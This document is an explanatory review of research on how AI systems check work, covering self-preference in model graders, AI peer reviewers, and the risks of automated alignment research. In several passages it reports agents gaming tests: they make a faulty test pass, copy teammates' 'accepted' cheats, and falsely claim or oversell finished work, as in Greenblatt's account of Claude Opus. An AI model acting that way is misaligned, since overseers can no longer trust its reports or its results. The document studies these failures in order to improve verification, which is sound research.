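Models seem more likely to correct a mistake when it appears to be someone else's than when it appears to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted identical errors either into a user's message or into the model's own earlier output. The 14 open models tested often corrected the user's error and missed their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's output removed most of the difference, so the models could find the errors but usually didn't check for them. The 14 did not include models that reason at length before answering, which may behave differently.

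*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) compared ratings that models gave to their own code patches. In a new conversation, a correct patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than an incorrect one. When the models rated a patch in the conversation where they had written it, the chance fell to 89–92%. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. These figures are far higher than the 53% in Cuadron and Gupta's study, probably because agents in that study submitted code only after it had passed their own tests, so the remaining mistakes were subtler.

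Evidence from documents is weaker. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A review in a new session scored an F1 of 28.6% and a review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%. Song first reported that a new session was clearly better than a single review in the original session, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that he couldn't verify the records of one run. Planted errors may understate the benefit of a new session, because the model didn't make them and the original session therefore contained no reasoning that supported them.

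*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test of Rajasekaran's method. It compares 17 ways of adding checks to the work of seven coding models. In some, the agent checked its own work, while in others a separate critic with a fresh context tested the work and returned its findings for one revision. The table shows the change in the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the models, on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Each range covers the different versions of a method.

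| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| A request to recheck before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic raised the total cost by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. Forcing the agent to recheck its work before finishing raised the cost by about half or more.

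Zhang and colleagues also tested 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as a playable game and a 3D product configurator. In blind comparisons with versions made without any added check, raters preferred those revised after a critic's review by a net 13 to 24 percentage points. Versions made with instructions to self-check did slightly worse than those with no added check, at −3.2 points. This is much better evidence than one engineer's impressions, but 18 tasks is a small number, and the raters judged both function and appearance. The critic was also a different model from the agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fresh context or the different model helped.

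The critics did better on the visual tasks when they saw only the request and the agent's changes. On Terminal-Bench, they did better when they could also read the record of how the agent had worked. This may be because the record helps a critic trace a technical fault, whereas a user sees only the finished page.

A fresh reviewer can also know too little to catch a mistake. Suppose a developer and an agent agree that a chat command should expire after 60 seconds, but the agent writes five minutes in the design. Nothing in the document looks wrong. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted faults like this in 47 design documents and gave the documents to new sessions of the same model, with or without the conversation that led to the design.

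| Type of fault | Found with the conversation | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| The design contradicts something agreed only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The design leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The fault is visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The first row partly reflects the experiment's design, because Farrag discarded contradictions that a reader could spot without the conversation. The last row is more surprising, because the reviewer wasn't noticeably worse at finding visible faults when the prompt presented the conversation as its own. However, the conversations were scripted, and Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged work they had actually just produced. The practical lesson for Outcomes is that the rubric should include every agreed requirement, because the grader gets no other information from the conversation.

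### Preference for a model's own work

A model that judges its own work in a new session no longer sees the earlier conversation, but it still has the same preferences. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade their own answers and one another's. Even on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contains no commas, some models were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was their own. The bias was much stronger when models compared two answers directly, which is a reason to prefer a rubric when a model has to judge its own work.

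On HealthBench's medical criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. It was worse for subjective matters such as communication than for accuracy, so it could well affect a grader of web design. But five of the 12 models were less likely to wrongly pass their own medical answers than those of unrelated models. A majority vote among models from different companies reduced the bias without removing it.

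Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a judge model from favouring its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that models judging medical answers ranked their own higher than outside judges did, whether or not they could see the models' names. They favoured answers from other models of the same family by about as much. The most likely explanation is that a model gives higher ranks to the kind of answer it would have written.

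Using a different model as the reviewer should therefore help, but there is little direct evidence. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), GPT-5.4 reviewed the same 30 pieces of work by Claude. It didn't score significantly differently from Claude in a new session, but the two found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A smaller model from another company offered no advantage. If a developer can afford two reviews, getting one from each of two strong models seems sensible.

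### When other agents see the verdict

So far the evaluator's verdict has gone only to the agent whose work it judged. But agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work, so a verdict can also influence agents that had no part in the work being judged. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Under the instructions, agents could not write code to fit particular tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test required. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared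 with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%.

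Vaid gives two explanations. The first is that an "accepted" label works like permission. Agents often cited the label in their reasoning, and even without a teammate's example, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The second is that a teammate's cheat shows agents a method that works, even when the cheat is labeled "rejected". Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore help, but Vaid hasn't tested that.

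Cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%) because the new agent couldn't see the cheat itself.

Warnings worked best before a verdict. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

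Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Nobody has run the same experiment on design, where a team might copy whatever style the evaluator last approved.

A separate verifier can still stop most cheats from reaching the user. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), asking agents to review their own code reduced copied cheats, but most of the models still produced some. Separate verifiers blocked most of these cheats, and some verifiers nearly eliminated them when the agents received the rejections as feedback. But most verifiers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the standard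 tests, so it is probably better for the verifier to judge the code before seeing the test result.

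## Scientific and safety research: AI reviewers where experts disagree

Scientific conferences choose papers by sending each one to several specialists, who judge whether the work is correct, new and important. The specialists often disagree, so anyone who builds an AI reviewer has to measure it against conflicting verdicts.

### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has measured this disagreement twice by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers from 2021. The table counts the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as rejected by both committees.

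| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. That gives a kappa of about 0.34, compared with 0.52 for the two invented editors who judged memos. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. They agreed much more about what to reject, since the other accepted only 14.9% of the papers one committee rejected. They agreed least about which papers deserved special presentation. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, but only 3 were on both lists.

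The organisers asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline. In 45% the reviewer stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an error in a proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other had missed, so not all the disagreements came from differences in taste.

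An earlier experiment, in 2014, gave similar results, with 43 split decisions on 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, used that year's scores to estimate how much of a score is personal opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *f* is the part on which reviewers of the paper agree, *b* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *ε* is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variance of *f* came to 1.28 and that of *ε* to 1.27. Once the organisers had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was therefore opinion that the other reviewers didn't share.

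Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find, and citations are a crude measure of importance. Still, one rejected paper got more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at identifying the strongest.

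Reviewers also disagree at conferences other than NeurIPS. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one set of reviewers scored one paper above another, a second set ranked the two the same way 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### AI advice for human reviewers

The first large trial left people to judge the papers and used AI to improve their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the 2025 ICLR conference, that checked reviews for vague comments, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked only, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system's feedback was that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, an open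 language model, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to get this advice and 22,364 to get none. Of the reviewers who received advice, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 reviews were by reviewers who had followed most of the advice, so the 89% figure doesn't describe the average effect.

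The advice made no significant difference to acceptance rates. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for advice and 30.8% of the rest. The system rarely flagged reviewers' misunderstandings of a paper, because its developers allowed this only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the mistake. The trial therefore shows that AI can make reviews clearer, but provides little evidence about whether it can tell good research from bad.

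### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, another large AI conference, had an AI system review the papers themselves. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, running code or searching the web where useful. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the submissions took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

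Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising new points. But they found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% had changed their view of the paper because of the AI review. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI, so the ratings may partly reflect their attitudes to AI.

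A separate test is consistent with the complaint. A model inserted 783 faults into papers from the previous year's conference, and the researchers compared the full system with a single request for a review.

| Aspect of the paper with the fault | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
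| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The significance stage had found 53% of the faults of that kind, so the system dropped some of them when it assembled the final review. The test counts missed faults but not false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything would score well.

### Predicting what a committee will accept

An AI system that produces research needs a verifier that gives an overall verdict. The AI Scientist, developed by Sakana AI and university researchers, generates an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer to judge the papers, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). It writes five reviews of a paper, then uses all five to decide whether to accept it.

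They tested it on past ICLR submissions by comparing its decisions with the conference's. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers it accepts and the share of rejected papers it rejects. It scored 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. One NeurIPS committee predicts the other's decisions equally well by this measure, but makes the opposite kind of mistake.

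| Judge | Accepted papers it accepts | Rejected papers it accepts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second NeurIPS committee | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer | 83% | 52% | 66% |

Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and accepts 32, roughly ICLR's rate. With these error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62 papers, more than half of which the conference had rejected. A second committee would accept about 27, more than half of which the conference had also accepted. The reviewer's strictness also depends heavily on the model it uses. *GUIDE* (2025) tested an earlier version with three models, which accepted 17%, 69% and 85% of papers when the actual acceptance rate was 31.7%.

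Lu and colleagues use the AI reviewer's scores to argue that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more computing power. Human reviewers at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions saw only three of the papers, which the team had chosen. One scored high enough to get in, but the team thought none was good enough for the main conference. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a preprint of the same work, the AI reviewer judges only the finished paper, as human reviewers usually do, so a faulty experiment can pass if the write-up doesn't reveal the fault.

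Newer AI reviewers predict conference decisions more accurately. *AppliedScientist* (2026) uses an AI reviewer to guide repeated revisions of a paper, and this reviewer matches the conference's decision 76.2% of the time. Rejecting every paper would match 68% of decisions at a conference that accepts 32%.

Even a verifier that perfectly predicted acceptance would be a poor test of whether research is true. Suppose a paper's main theorem is false, but only one reviewer in ten would notice. A committee of three would miss the mistake with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and would then accept the paper if nothing else was wrong with it. A verifier that found the mistake and rejected the paper would be marked wrong 73% of the time if it were scored against the committee's decisions. Training it on such decisions would teach it to accept papers with mistakes that most reviewers miss.

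Agreement among AI reviewers doesn't show that their judgments are correct. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models disagree with one another less often than the NeurIPS committees did, and treats this as a sign of reliability. Cortes and Lawrence had already pointed out that two committees would agree perfectly and be wrong if both accepted papers for having many references. They add that if committees must make errors, it may be better for them to make different ones, since a good but unusual paper then has a chance elsewhere.

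### Judging the criticisms one by one

A more informative test is to ask experts whether each criticism in a review is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours doing this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated 2,960 criticisms by human and AI reviewers and named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

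| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but more of their criticisms were worth acting on. The comparison may slightly favor the AI reviewers, because they could list only five points per paper, whereas human reviewers could add as many small remarks as they liked. The last column also depends heavily on who does the rating. When two scientists rated the same criticism as significant, marginal or not significant, they agreed only 59.9% of the time (kappa = 0.31).

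Of the AI criticisms, 26% appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct, so an AI reviewer adds something to a human panel. A second and third AI reviewer add less because AI reviewers repeat each other more than humans do. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs Kim and colleagues compared, versus about 3% for two humans. Part of this overlap may come from asking every model for its five main points in the same way.

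The most favourable result so far is from October 2026. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays its reviewers well, and had Claude Opus review the same papers. As Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs. Three former journal editors looked at ten of the pairs and chose the AI review 87% of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, and GPT-5.5 may favour the kind of review Claude writes. Still, King and Worthington run rapidPeer and had expected to find a good case for human reviewing. They now worry that AI reviews could push papers towards conventional arguments.

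Not all the evidence agrees. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

### How automated safety research could mislead

A bad conference decision usually does limited harm, because authors can submit elsewhere and later research can expose mistakes. The stakes are much higher when the research is about whether a powerful AI system is safe to use. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, may soon depend on AI agents for much of its work. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that relying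 on agents this way could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps people study the next. This research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

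Nobody can check this estimate directly, because it would be reckless to give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. Researchers instead test the model's honesty, examine its internal activity or experiment on weaker models, and then judge what the results mean for the powerful one. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, but people do it reliably. Bowkis and colleagues say the same of writing, which is hard to reconcile with the weak agreement among readers of literary excerpts.

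Experts can be wrong together. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. Experiments eventually corrected that mistake, as they usually do in physics. In alignment, the correction could come too late, because an overoptimistic assessment may lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the error.

Human researchers make such errors too, so the argument also depends on an AI's errors being harder to catch. The main reason they would be is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 50 arithmetic slips and 50 unjustified assumptions, and reviewers catch 90% of the slips but 10% of the assumptions. They find 50 errors and miss 50. If training then eliminates the slips, reviewers find only 5 errors, so the work looks far cleaner, but they still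 miss 45.

Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later, agents may use concepts that people can't follow, and they may produce so much work that reviewers have to rush.

The last step is to combine the studies' results into an overall assessment. Suppose a model has an even chance of being a schemer, and ten studies test it. A safe model passes each study 80% of the time and a schemer 40%. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is a schemer falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case schemers pass as often as safe models. The chance that the model is a schemer is then about 9%, and a hundred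 more studies of the same kind would barely lower it. An assessment that treated the studies as independent would understate the risk by a factor of more than 90, even if each study were flawless. Agents built from the same model, trained on the same data and rewarded by the same verifier are especially likely to share assumptions like this.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both unfinished. Developers could train agents on related tasks that are easy to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But confirming that it has carried over requires the same judgement that is missing. Developers could also split a hard question into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate it in front of a human judge. Some of the easier questions would still require judgement, and existing methods have no good way to combine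 uncertain answers that depend on one another.

The argument shows how false confidence could arise, but not how likely it is. The medical experiments give some support to its claim about training, since a weak verifier's new credits were increasingly wrong as training went on. The overlap that Kim and colleagues found among AI reviewers also fits the worry about shared errors, although reviewers that make the same correct criticisms don't necessarily miss the same faults. But AI reviewers in their study also raised many valid points that no human had made, so they may catch some of the errors that human approval lets through.

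### Overselling work that is hard to check

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that current agents already do something close to this. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. He saw this mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

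In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it admitted it hadn't.

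A separate copy of the model, acting as reviewer, gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work when he told it not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had succeeded when it had failed, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress. Checks he designed for particular faults solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. He expects general-purpose checks to do worse.

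These are one researcher's experiences with two models that newer ones have since replaced. He used them in an unusual way, often running them unattended on tasks near the limit of their ability. He says it is often unclear whether a failure came from bad motives or a lack of skill, and he doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging anything. Other users told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

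Many people, especially at AI companies, disagree with Greenblatt's overall view. Anthropic described its next model, Mythos Preview, as the best-aligned it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt suspects that such measurements miss uses like his, and points out that Mythos still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to. Bowkis and colleagues cite similar company figures for other models. Without such instructions, Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. One reader of Greenblatt's post had seen similar behaviour in AI Village, where agents marked hacking challenges as complete without solving them.

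Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Claude Opus 5.5's honesty about the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments also suggests improvement. But Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist where experts often disagree and no program can help, because companies have less reason to fix it there and are less able to tell whether they have.

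### Is evaluating research easier than doing it?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. He has long argued that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, particularly with AI assistance. If so, people can safely delegate work they couldn't have done themselves, as long as they can recognise when it is good. Bowkis and colleagues name a 2022 proposal of his as one source of the plan they examine.

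Evaluating work clearly takes less time and money than doing it. A reviewer can read in an afternoon what took a team months, and AAAI's system found three quarters of the planted errors in correctness for less than a dollar a paper. The NeurIPS committees showed that evaluation is also fairly dependable for rejecting weak work. But they agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, which matters here because a safety assessment is a decision to accept. Greenblatt adds that on the most confusing problems, checking may not be much easier than doing the work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Leike himself, in 2025, as saying that there has been little progress in training agents on tasks of this kind.

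Some alignment research has a score that anyone can check. In one line of work, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model trained on weak labels has then recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, or 75% of the gap. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Wen and others in which agents tried to increase the share of the gap recovered. It is easy to check whether an agent has increased it, but much harder to judge what a high share implies about supervising a future model that might be scheming.

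Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the disagreement more directly by giving non-experts questions that only experts can judge and seeing whether AI assistance brings them to the experts' answers. If it does, that would support Leike's view. If the non-experts become more confident without becoming more accurate, the same could happen to experts on questions beyond them.
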